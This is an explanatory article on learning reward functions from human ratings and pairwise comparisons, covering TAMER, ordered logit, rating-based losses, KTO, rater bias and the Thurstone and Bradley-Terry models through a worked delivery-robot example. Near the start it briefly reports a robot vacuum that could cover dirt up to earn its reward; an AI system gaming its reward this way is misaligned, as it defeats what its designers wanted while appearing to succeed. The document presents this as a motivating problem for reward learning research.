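# Ratings and Comparisons: Absolute and Relative Human Feedback for Learning Reward Functions

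## What are absolute and relative feedback, and what is learned from them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a language model, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward by giving each state, action or response a number, which is higher for what someone wants more. For many tasks nobody knows how to write this function down, so developers estimate it from people's judgements. Feedback is absolute when a person judges one piece of behaviour on its own, by scoring or approving it, and relative when they compare two or more pieces, by choosing between them or ranking them.

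### Why the reward function comes from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to score how well the robot is doing from raw sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write such a function. A simpler one is easy to write, but the agent may then score well without doing what anyone wanted. For example, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no more dirt, so it may cover the dirt up.

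They list other problems. A reward function often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and it is hard to balance the two. Some outcomes should carry an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer makes up a finite one. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, cite work on medical treatment that assigned the patient's death a reward of −60. When aims conflict, the designer has to set a rate of exchange between them, which may not be known.

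One way around this is to infer the reward from watching an expert do the task, but that requires someone who can do it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives two examples where this is hard: piloting a helicopter, and controlling a robot with more moving parts than a simple control panel can handle. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter may still be able to tell whether it is flying well.

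That person could in principle give the reward at every step, but the agents that Christiano and colleagues had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the agent would sit idle while waiting for each reward. So researchers put a reward model between the person and the agent. This is a trained network or formula that estimates the reward function from a limited number of judgements and then supplies the rewards for everything the person never saw. The person who gives the judgements is called the annotator, though an AI system can also fill this role.

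An annotator seldom judges single steps. The usual unit is a segment, a short stretch of the agent's behaviour; in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues it was a video clip of one to two seconds. The reward model gives a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers over a segment, or over a whole run, is the return. (Many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Christiano and colleagues did not.) The process then goes round in a loop:

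1. The agent acts, and a program picks segments from what it did.
2. The annotator judges them.
3. The reward model fits itself to all the judgements so far.
4. The agent trains on the model's numbers, behaves differently, and produces new segments to judge.

In this way, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human work. For a language model, people usually judge a whole response, and the reward model gives one number to the prompt and response together.

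### Three runs of a delivery robot

To illustrate the two kinds of question, suppose a robot carries parcels through an office. What the staff want amounts to 8 points for handing over the parcel, minus 1 for each minute on the way and minus 5 for bumping into somebody, though none of them could write this down. In run A the robot delivers in two minutes, in run B it takes three, and in run C it takes two but bumps into a visitor. The true returns are 6, 5 and 1.

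A rater watches one run at a time and answers a question such as "How good was this run, from 1 to 10?" For runs A, B and C, whose returns are 6, 5 and 1, the ratings might be 9, 8 and 3. The ratings don't have to match the returns, because the rater never sees the returns and has to decide what a 9 means. A comparer watches two runs side by side and answers "Which was better?" Across the three possible pairs, a careful comparer picks A over B, A over C and B over C.

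Anyone with the scores could work out the choices, but not the reverse, because the three choices would be the same if C had been only slightly worse than B. Wirth and colleagues note that, in general, a rating implicitly contains more information than a choice, but that it is unclear whether a person can convey the extra information reliably.

### How many items, and how much in the answer

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally defines absolute feedback as a single target and a number, and relative feedback as several targets and a relation between them (better, worse or equal). For feedback to be relative, the annotator must also see the targets at the same time and compare them explicitly, so a rater who remembers yesterday's run while rating today's is still giving absolute feedback.

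That definition combines two things that can vary separately: how many items the annotator sees, and whether the answer is ordinal (order only) or cardinal (order and the size of differences).

| | Order only | Order and size |
|---|---|---|
| **One item** | Approve or disapprove: "Was run C acceptable?" No. | Numeric score: "How good was run C, from 1 to 10?" 3. |
| **Two items** | Pairwise choice: "Which was better, B or C?" B. | Choice with a stated strength: "Which was better, and by how much?" B, by a lot. |

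All four cells are in use. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, gives examples from language models: thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, scores from 1 to 5, plain choices between two responses, and graded choices. One common scale for graded choices has five points with a tie in the middle, while the scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models had eight points and no tie, which forced the annotator to favor one response.

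People who argue that comparisons are better than ratings usually have the bottom left and top right cells in mind, which differ in both respects. If a pairwise choice is less noisy than a score, that may be because the annotator had something to compare with, or because the annotator had to give less information.

The table's categories are not sharply separated, either. A score from 1 to 10 shows the size of a difference only if the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 8 to 9, and the same goes for "slightly better" and "much better". Judging a single item can also involve a comparison. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats approval as a hidden comparison, in which the annotator approves when the behaviour beats what they expected and disapproves when it falls short. Suppose the office staff expect a run worth 4. They approve A and B and disapprove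 C. After a month of good service they expect 5.5, and now they disapprove B, though the run itself has not changed. Knox and Stone suspected that their own trainers raised their standards in this way as the agent improved, but they had not tested it.

### Answers as noisy evidence

The methods in this field assume that an annotator attaches some value to each item, called the latent utility, which nobody can observe directly, and that the annotator's answer is noisy evidence of it. For a segment of behaviour, researchers usually equate the latent utility with the return. Jeon and colleagues apply the idea broadly, treating anything a person does in response to a robot, whether picking a clip, correcting an arm or hitting the off switch, as a choice from a set of options. The better an option is by the person's own reward function, the more likely the person is to choose it, and a separate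 parameter describes how reliably the person picks the best one. Researchers still build on this framework; *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and off switches.

To learn a reward function from noisy answers, one computes the likelihood of a given reward function, which is the probability of those answers if that reward function were the true one.

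Suppose there are two candidate reward functions for the delivery robot. The first is the true one, which gives A a return of 6 and C a return of 1. The second leaves out the penalty for bumps, so it gives both runs a return of 6. Annotators compare A with C ten times, and nine of the ten answers favour A. If the first candidate is right, and annotators pick the better of two runs with returns of 6 and 1 95% of the time, the probability of those ten answers is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.03. Under the second candidate, the runs are equally good and each answer is equally likely to favour either one, so the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The first candidate fits the answers better because it makes them about 32 times as likely.

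Without the allowance for mistakes, the one stray answer would have given the true reward function a likelihood of zero, and the wrong candidate would have won. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the agreement their model predicts never exceeds 95%, however much better one option in the pair is.

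Ratings work the same way. A score of 3 for run C is probable if C has a low utility and improbable if C is as good as A. But the formula that links utility to the answer is different. The standard choices for comparisons are the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, while for scores it is often a bell curve around the true value. Once the formula is fixed, a learner can keep a probability distribution over reward functions and shift it towards the more likely ones as answers come in (Bayesian inference), or it can search for the single reward function with the highest likelihood. Researchers nearly always use the second method for large neural networks, because the first takes too much computation.

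Learning a reward function from feedback does not require people to have a number in mind for every run or paragraph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the usual comparison model provides a workable likelihood without making that claim about human values, and that the learned number represents whatever the annotators responded to in the items they saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise treats the reward as an unobserved quantity that must be inferred from people's answers.

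### From scores to comparisons

The first agents that learned interactively from people learned from something like scores, and Knox and Stone describe several. Two groups trained robotic and simulated dogs the way one clicker-trains a real dog, with a signal for "good" and none for "bad". Cobot, a software agent in an online social world, treated its users' reactions as reward. Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, trained a model to predict a trainer's signals of approval and disapproval. After each signal, it corrected the model based on the prediction error. It changed nothing when there was no signal, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention. The agent then chose the action with the highest predicted immediate approval, without summing over the future. Knox and Stone told trainers without a computing background that they would train an agent to play Tetris "through positive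 and negative reinforcement", with about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of actual training.

In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a behaviour and an expert rank it against earlier ones. They worked on swarms of small robots. In *APRIL* (2012), they wrote that an expert can hardly design a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour for such swarms, but can often still rank what the robots do. The other group, Cheng and colleagues, argued that comparisons of actions are often more natural and easier to obtain than numbers. That may well be true, but their first case study could not show it for people, because its comparisons came from simulated trials. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, added that in many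 domains numerical feedback is either missing or made up to suit the algorithm.

Those are mostly arguments against hand-written rewards, and human ratings would answer several of them just as well as human comparisons. The argument against ratings came from Christiano and colleagues, who brought comparisons to deep neural networks in 2017. They chose comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially in simulated robotics. Their paper includes an experiment that tests both kinds of feedback, but a program supplied perfect scores from the task's true reward, so the experiment measures how well a network learns from each kind and not how consistently people give them.

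Language-model training adopted comparisons along with the rest of the method. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" dates only from the early 2020s and at first meant learning from relative feedback in particular. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice still trains on pairs, reduces any graded answer to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as extra information. The reason for using comparisons has also been passed on, though not always as a finding. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that comparisons are widely used because people are "assumed" to find them easier than absolute scores.

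Some recent work has moved away from simple binary comparisons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) starts from the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, but calls binary choices ambiguous and noisy in practice and lets annotators state preferences in a freer form. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) argues that a binary choice carries little information and that ratings and graded choices carry more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward models built on rubrics, in which an evaluator, typically another language model, scores a response on each of several written criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

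## How is a reward function learned from ratings, and what does that assume about the rater?

The designer of a reward learner has to decide what a rating of 8 out of 10 means. It could be a measurement of the reward, so that going from 7 to 8 is the same increase in reward as going from 2 to 3. It could be a category between 7 and 9, at an unknown distance from each. Or it could mean only that the item is better than every item with a lower score. If the designer assumes less about the rater, the learner gets less information from each rating.

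### Scores as measurements

In the simplest model, a score is the item's latent utility plus noise that follows a bell curve centred on zero. The most likely reward function is then the one that minimizes the total squared difference between its outputs and the scores, so the learner can fit it by ordinary least squares. If three people score the same run 7, 8 and 9, and nothing else is known about it, the estimate is 8.

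TAMER, the system that Knox and Stone built, works this way on single actions. Its model Ĥ(s, a) is an estimate of H(s, a), the trainer's signal for action a in state s. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, did the same with a neural network. Their loss for one signal h is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w accounts for the delay between an action and the trainer's button press. Warnell and colleagues apply each signal only to the actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds before it. After 15 minutes of feedback, their agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

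Knox and Stone point out that H, the function TAMER learns from a trainer's ratings, is not quite a reward function. A trainer who disapproves of a Tetris move has already considered the trouble it will cause later, so TAMER can choose actions by immediate approval alone. This requires H to rank the actions in each state correctly, but the sizes of the differences don't matter.

They do matter if the learner treats scores as rewards and trades them off against each other. The rater in the delivery example gave runs A, B and C scores of 9, 8 and 3. A and B differ by one minute, and A and C differ by one bump, so the scores imply a penalty of 1 point for a minute and 6 for a bump. The true penalty for a bump is 5. A robot trained on these scores would take a detour of up to six minutes to avoid bumping into somebody, but the staff would want a detour of at most five.

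### Scores as ordered categories

Many scales use words, and there is no reason why "okay" should be exactly halfway between "bad" and "good". The ordered logit, a standard statistical model for such data, places cut points on the scale of latent utility. Each category covers the stretch between two cut points, and noise sometimes carries a rating over the boundary. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, who extend the model to graded comparisons, give its basic form as

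P(rating at most k) = logistic(cut_k − r)

where r is the utility and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the staff rate runs as bad, okay or good, with cut points at 2 and 5.5. Run B has a return of 5. Its probability of "bad" is logistic(2 − 5), or about 0.05. Its probability of "okay" or worse is logistic(5.5 − 5), or about 0.62, so "okay" alone gets about 0.58, and "good" gets the remaining 0.38. The same calculation for all three runs gives:

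| | Return | Bad | Okay | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 6 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| **Run B** | 5 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| **Run C** | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

A learner working from ratings adjusts the reward function and the cut points together to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. The loss for each rating is the negative logarithm of its probability.

If the staff rate A good, B okay and C bad, the probability of those three ratings under the true reward function is 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.73, or about 0.26. A reward function with no penalty for bumps gives C a return of 6, and a run with that return has only a 0.02 chance of being rated bad. With the same cut points, the probability of the three ratings under this reward function is about 0.006, so they are about 40 times as likely under the true one.

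*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox for tuning walking robots and exoskeletons, divides the distance between the utility and the cut point by a noise parameter. In the example, doubling the noise raises run A's chance of a "bad" rating from 0.02 to 0.12. Tucker and colleagues cited earlier studies to set the noise higher for ratings than for comparisons, and did not estimate it from their own users.

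The ordered logit doesn't need equal steps between ratings, so "okay" can cover a wide range and "good" a narrow one. Some recent methods combine the reading of ratings as ordered classes with the reading of them as numbers. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating as both and learns how to weight the two. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language reward model predict a probability distribution over ordered quality levels, and anchors the levels with labels of absolute quality.

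### Two loss functions for rated behaviour

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a different formula for the categories. They rescale the predicted returns of all the rated segments so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and they divide that range into classes with boundaries R₀ = 0, R₁, R₂ and so on up to 1. The probability that a segment with rescaled return R gets rating i is proportional to

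exp(−k (R − Rᵢ)(R − Rᵢ₊₁))

If R lies inside class i, one bracket is positive and the other is negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other class the exponent is negative or zero, so the segment's own class gets the highest probability. The constant k describes how careful the rater is, and a high k makes ratings in the wrong class rare. The loss is again the negative log probability of the person's rating, summed over all segments.

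White and colleagues sort the segments by predicted return and place the boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the rater assigned to it. If the rater called 20 of 100 segments bad, the 20 with the lowest predicted returns fall into the "bad" class, even if the rater called a different 20 bad. This accounts for some people giving more high ratings than others. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the scheme but replaces the human rater with an AI model that can interpret images.

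Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor prove in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that this loss can exclude the true reward function, because the loss goes down when the predicted returns within a class bunch together, even if the true returns are spread out.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the staff rate A and B good and C bad. The true returns of 6, 5 and 1 rescale to 1, 0.8 and 0, and the boundary falls at 0.4. With k set to 10, the total loss is about 0.039. A reward function that leaves out travel time gives A and B the same return, so the rescaled returns are 1, 1 and 0, the boundary moves to 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.020. The wrong reward function has the lower loss because it removes a real difference between two runs that got the same rating.

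The published proof uses a slightly different counterexample, in which all the true returns in a class lie a little off its midpoint. Kharyal and colleagues follow White and colleagues in taking the loss to be lowest at the midpoint. That isn't right for the top and bottom classes, because the R² terms in the formula cancel and the probability of the top rating keeps rising until R reaches 1. But the conclusion still holds, as the delivery example shows.

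Their own method, R4, has no boundaries and uses only the order of the classes. At each training step it draws one run from each class, ranks these runs by predicted return, and takes the average squared difference between the ranks and the classes. Suppose C is bad (class 0), B is okay (1) and A is good (2). The true reward function ranks them 0, 1 and 2, so the loss is zero. A reward function that takes off only half a point for a bump gives C a return of 5.5. It ranks C above B, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. (The software uses approximate ranks, because a neural network needs a loss that changes smoothly.)

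The proof that R4 cannot exclude the true reward function assumes that ratings are free of noise, meaning that each class corresponds to a range of true returns and the rater never puts a run in the wrong class. Ranking one run from each class by true return then always gives the order of the classes, so the true reward function has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Conversely, any reward function with zero loss on every possible draw must put every run above all the runs in lower classes. R4's solutions are therefore exactly the reward functions that preserve the order of the rater's classes, and the ratings cannot rule out any of them. One of these has a bump penalty of 2, which puts C at 4, still below B.

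The proof also requires a network that can represent the true reward function and ranks that are exact or nearly exact. With five classes, the ranks can be off by up to about 0.39.

The noise-free assumption is much harder to satisfy. If a rater clicks "bad" for run A by mistake, the true reward function no longer has zero loss. Kharyal and colleagues also analyse noisy ratings, ignoring the randomness in which runs are drawn, and find that R4 fits each run's average rating. It still ranks the runs correctly as long as better runs get higher ratings on average.

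The assumption also tilts the comparison between the two methods. White and colleagues' formula expects mistakes, and the proof tests it on a rater who makes none. If people really did make mistakes at the rates in the formula, and the boundaries were in the right places, the true reward function would have the lowest expected loss, as it does for any likelihood that matches how the data arose. So the proof is a good reason to worry about White and colleagues' loss when raters are careful, but it doesn't show that R4 is better for careless ones. (R4 did train better agents in its authors' experiments, including some with human raters.)

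### Approval and disapproval

Two categories need only one cut point, so the ordered logit becomes P(approve) = logistic(r − cut). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related formula to train language models on responses people marked as desirable or undesirable.

KTO doesn't train a separate reward model. The reward r for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability before this training. The cut point, z₀, is the average of that reward over the model's own current responses, which Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate roughly in practice. The cut point therefore moves during training, and KTO compares each response with the model's typical output at that stage. In the default version, the loss is 1 − logistic(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable response and 1 − logistic(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one, where β controls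 how sharply the loss changes around the cut point.

A likelihood would use the negative logarithm here, which grows without limit when a label strongly contradicts the model. KTO's loss levels off at 1, so such labels have almost no effect on training. This partly protects against wrong clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

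In the 2024 KTO tests, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school-level maths problems. It solved 42.5% when the logarithm replaced the levelling-off loss, and 49.5% when there was no moving cut point. But the approvals in these tests came from comparisons. The researchers marked the preferred response in each pair as desirable and the other as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. The results therefore show how the loss function behaves, but not that people who click a thumbs-up button judge against a moving average.

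For numerical scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold, treating everything above it as desirable, and giving more weight to extreme scores. But if one rater's "6" means the same as another's "4", a threshold of 5 will count the first as desirable and the second as undesirable, even though the raters made the same judgment.

### What has to be true of the rater

All these methods assume that the rater has a stable inner scale, so that a run worth 5 is as likely to be rated "good" today as next month. They also assume that the rating depends only on the item, not on what the rater saw before it. KTO relaxes this assumption a little, but its moving standard comes from a formula and might not match the rater's. If a data set combines several people's ratings, the methods also assume that those people share the same scale.

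Raters still need a shared scale when a method uses only the order of the classes. Suppose Ana calls a run good if it is worth at least 5.5, and Ben if it is worth at least 4. Ana rates a run worth 5 as okay, and Ben rates a run worth 4.5 as good. If R4 pools their ratings, it will learn to score Ben's run higher, even though both raters applied their own standards correctly. In the R4 study, participants could choose their own scales and used from 4 to 12 classes. Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so the study doesn't test the effect of pooling such ratings.

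The standard model of these personal differences is

rating = true reward + bias + noise

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, credit this rating model to earlier work by Janowski and Pinson. The noise averages out over many ratings, but the bias does not. A bias that adds the same amount to every item does little harm, because the differences between that rater's scores stay the same. A bias that depends on the item is worse. Suppose run A deserves a 6 and run B a 5, but A passes the rater's desk and disturbs them, so they take 1.5 points off its score. Then A averages 4.5 and B averages 5, so the worse run ranks higher, and more ratings from the same person would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

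Ji and colleagues consider this model too pessimistic. They argue that a person's bias should not stop them from identifying the best option on average, and they propose a model in which the average rating can be any function of the true reward that preserves its order. In their example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Order preservation is an assumption about people, and the rater who dislikes noise at their desk would violate it.

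Even a bias that preserves order is safe only if the agent makes one choice at a time, the setting Ji and colleagues study. Suppose a robot can take two steps worth 0.5 each, or one step worth 0.9 and another worth 0. The first plan is better, by 1.0 to 0.9. But a rater who scores each step using the squared function gives the first plan 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the second 0.81 + 0 = 0.81, so the learner picks the second plan even though the rater put the individual steps in the right order.

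### Scores that follow the agent's progress

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar idea by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain cells. The workers scored each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

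The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For the first two rounds it was bad (it walked through the forbidden cells), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the best route). In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers scored the same first step. The average score was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. A learner that took these scores as rewards would give the same step a positive or negative reward depending on how the dog had behaved in earlier rounds.

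MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do. On this account, the office staff change their minds about run B, which is worth 5, because its advantage falls from +1 when the robot usually earns 4 to −0.5 when it usually earns 5.5. Once the robot has fully adopted a good habit, the habit's advantage is zero, because it is now what the robot usually does. A learner that fits rewards to the scores will wrongly lower its estimate of the habit as the praise fades, and may abandon it. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER unlearned behaviour in this way in one of their robot trials.

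Their alternative, COACH, skips the reward function. After each action, it makes that action more or less likely in proportion to the trainer's score, so a score of zero means no change is needed. COACH converges to a local optimum if the scores equal the advantage on average. They used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to neural networks that learn from raw images of a Minecraft world. But COACH also depends on interpreting the trainer's feedback correctly. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that it can behave sub-optimally whether trainers give advantages, rewards or comments on which action is right. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

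The dog experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the agent's past behaviour, since fatigue cannot explain why one group praises the same step that another punishes. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure the advantage. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again has done neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but the workers gave it −18.3. They may have been judging it against both the goal and its past behaviour. The workers also knew from the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, which may have encouraged them to think about improvement. People who rate recorded clips in random order know less about the agent's past behaviour, so the effect could be smaller for them.

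### Correcting for the rater

The simplest fix is to normalise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and usually dividing by the spread of their scores. If a harsh rater gives runs A, B and C scores of 7, 6 and 1 and a lenient one gives them 10, 9 and 4, subtracting each rater's average makes the two sets identical.

This works because both people rated the same runs. Suppose instead that one of them sees runs worth 1, 2 and 3, the other sees runs worth 6, 7 and 8, and both score them perfectly. After normalisation, the run worth 3 has a score of +1 and the run worth 6 has a score of −1. Assigning many runs to each rater at random makes this error unlikely. The error is harder to avoid when the agent improves from week to week, because normalising each week's scores removes the improvement along with any change in the rater's standards.

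For ordered categories, the learner can fit separate cut points for each rater and a single reward function for all of them. If a harsh rater's cut points are 3 and 6.5 and a lenient rater's are 1 and 4.5, the harsh rater calls run A "good" with probability 0.38 and the lenient one with probability 0.82. The learner can then treat the harsh rater's "good" as stronger evidence of high reward. Fitting White and colleagues' boundaries to each person separately has a similar effect.

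Estimating cut points takes data. In the R4 study, where each participant's model learned from 100 ratings, some people used a class for only one run, which gives little information about where the class begins and ends. The learner can distinguish a harsh rater from one who saw worse runs only if the two saw some of the same runs, or runs similar enough for the reward function to link them.

Neither repair helps with a bias that depends on the item. The rater who marks down run A because the robot passes their desk can still have a normal average and cut points. More raters help if their biases differ, but not if the robot passes everyone's desk and they all mark the run down for it.

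Fixed cut points also don't help when a rater's standards rise over time. One could let the cut points move, but then a rater who has become stricter looks the same as an agent that has become worse. To tell them apart, one can mix some old runs in with the new ones. The old runs haven't changed, so if their scores drop by more than the usual noise, the rater has become stricter.

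## How is a reward function learned from comparisons?

A harsh rater and a lenient one give the same run different scores, but they can still agree on which of two runs is better, because each rater applies the same standard to both runs. A learner that works from plain choices therefore doesn't need cut points, but it does need a formula for how often people pick the better of two items, given how much better it is.

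### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

The usual formulas go back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly, such as two handwriting samples, do not always give the same answer. He proposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment.

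Suppose the impressions of each item follow a bell curve around its latent utility u, with the same standard deviation σ for every item, and that the impressions of two items vary independently. The difference between two impressions then also follows a bell curve, centred on the gap in utility and wider by a factor of √2. So

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x), the normal distribution function, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the delivery example, runs A and B have returns of 6 and 5. If σ is 1, people pick A with probability Φ(0.71), or 0.76. Thurstone used the formula in reverse: if people pick A 76% of the time, A's utility must be about one σ above B's.

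This is the simplest of Thurstone's five cases. The general law allows each item its own σ and allows the two impressions to be correlated. Someone in a generous mood will think better of both samples, which makes the correlation positive and the choice more reliable. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability of picking A rises from 0.76 to 0.84. Contrast makes the correlation negative and the choice less reliable, because an unusually good sample can make the other look worse. Thurstone points out that these refinements need more data. If every item has its own σ and all pairs share one correlation, solving for the unknowns requires at least five items, which give ten pairs to compare and nine unknowns.

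### From the bell curve to the Bradley-Terry model

Thurstone did not insist on the bell curve and suggested that others might try different shapes. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, follows from his account if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, for which

P(noise at most x) = exp(−e^(−x))

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. It turns the comparison into a race:

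1. Gumbel noise is the same as −log Y, where Y is a random waiting time of the kind that describes radioactive decay.
2. The impression of A, u_A − log Y_A, is therefore larger than the impression of B exactly when Y_A / e^(u_A) is smaller than Y_B / e^(u_B).
3. Dividing such a waiting time by e^u gives another one, for an event that happens at a rate of e^u. The annotator picks the item whose event happens first.
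4. An event with rate e^(u_A) comes before one with rate e^(u_B) with probability e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by e^(u_A) gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = logistic(u_A − u_B)

Suppose runs A, B and C have returns of 6, 5 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability logistic(1) = 0.73, B beats C with probability logistic(4) = 0.98, and A beats C with probability logistic(5) = 0.99. Bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation would give 0.71, 0.99 and 0.997, so the two models are hard to tell apart from pairwise comparisons. They differ most in how often blatant mistakes should occur. Someone would prefer C to A about once in 150 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, and about once in 340 under the bell curve. Tucker and colleagues tried both in their robotics toolbox and found that the logistic version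 worked better, which they attributed to its heavier tails.

A person can also choose among more than two runs. The probability that someone picks A from all three runs is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + e¹), or 0.73, while B gets 0.27 and C gets 0.005. The odds of A against B are 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is on offer. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. People may not obey this assumption.

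Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that satisfies the axiom for sets of three as well as for pairs. He also derived Gumbel noise from a weaker condition. Suppose someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and the host puts out ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same, and among models of Thurstone's type only the Gumbel version guarantees this.

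These probabilities depend only on the differences between returns. Adding 10 to all three returns makes them 16, 15 and 11, which multiplies every rate in the race by e¹⁰ and leaves each run's chance of winning unchanged. Subtracting 10 makes them −4, −5 and −9 and also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices whether any of the runs was worth making. Christiano and colleagues chose the arbitrary constant by shifting the learned rewards to average zero. For language models, the constant can differ for every prompt, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt.

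### Fitting the reward model

Christiano and colleagues put the reward model's predicted returns for the two segments into the Bradley-Terry formula and compare the resulting probabilities with the annotator's answer. Their loss for one pair is the cross-entropy

−μ₁ log P(1 over 2) − μ₂ log P(2 over 1)

where μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. If the annotator prefers segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and the loss is simply the negative log probability of that choice. If the annotator calls the segments equally good, both are 0.5. If the annotator cannot compare them, the pair is left out.

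Under the true reward function, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers A to B, 1.31 if they prefer B, and 0.81 if they call the runs equal. The loss for an "equal" answer is lowest, at 0.69, when the model predicts the same return for both runs, so training on these answers moves the two predictions closer together.

Christiano and colleagues then replace P with 0.9 × P + 0.05, because they assume that 10% of answers are random. With this adjustment, one careless click for C over A adds 2.9 to the true reward function's loss instead of 5.0, and no single answer can add more than 3.0.

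The model learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters slightly to lower the loss. Suppose it starts with no penalty for bumps, so it predicts a return of 6 for both A and C, and an annotator picks A. Ignoring random answers, the model gave that choice a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.5. The update raises A's predicted return and lowers C's in proportion to that error. Both runs contain a delivery and two minutes of travel, so the changes to those rewards cancel. Only C contains a bump, so the penalty for bumps rises, from 0 to 0.5 with a step size of 1. The model now gives A a probability of 0.62, and a second identical answer would add only 0.38 to the penalty.

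When the penalty is near 5, another vote for A adds less than 0.01, while a mistaken vote for C takes off 0.99. These changes balance if annotators choose C about once in 150 comparisons. The learner therefore infers the penalty's size from how often annotators make mistakes, though none of them states a size. If nobody ever chose C, the penalty would keep growing. One safeguard is to penalize large network weights, as Christiano and colleagues did. Comparisons between runs with similar returns are more useful for estimating the penalty. For example, C should win 27% of the time against a run that avoids the bump but takes six minutes, for a return of 2. A few dozen answers are enough to estimate that rate roughly.

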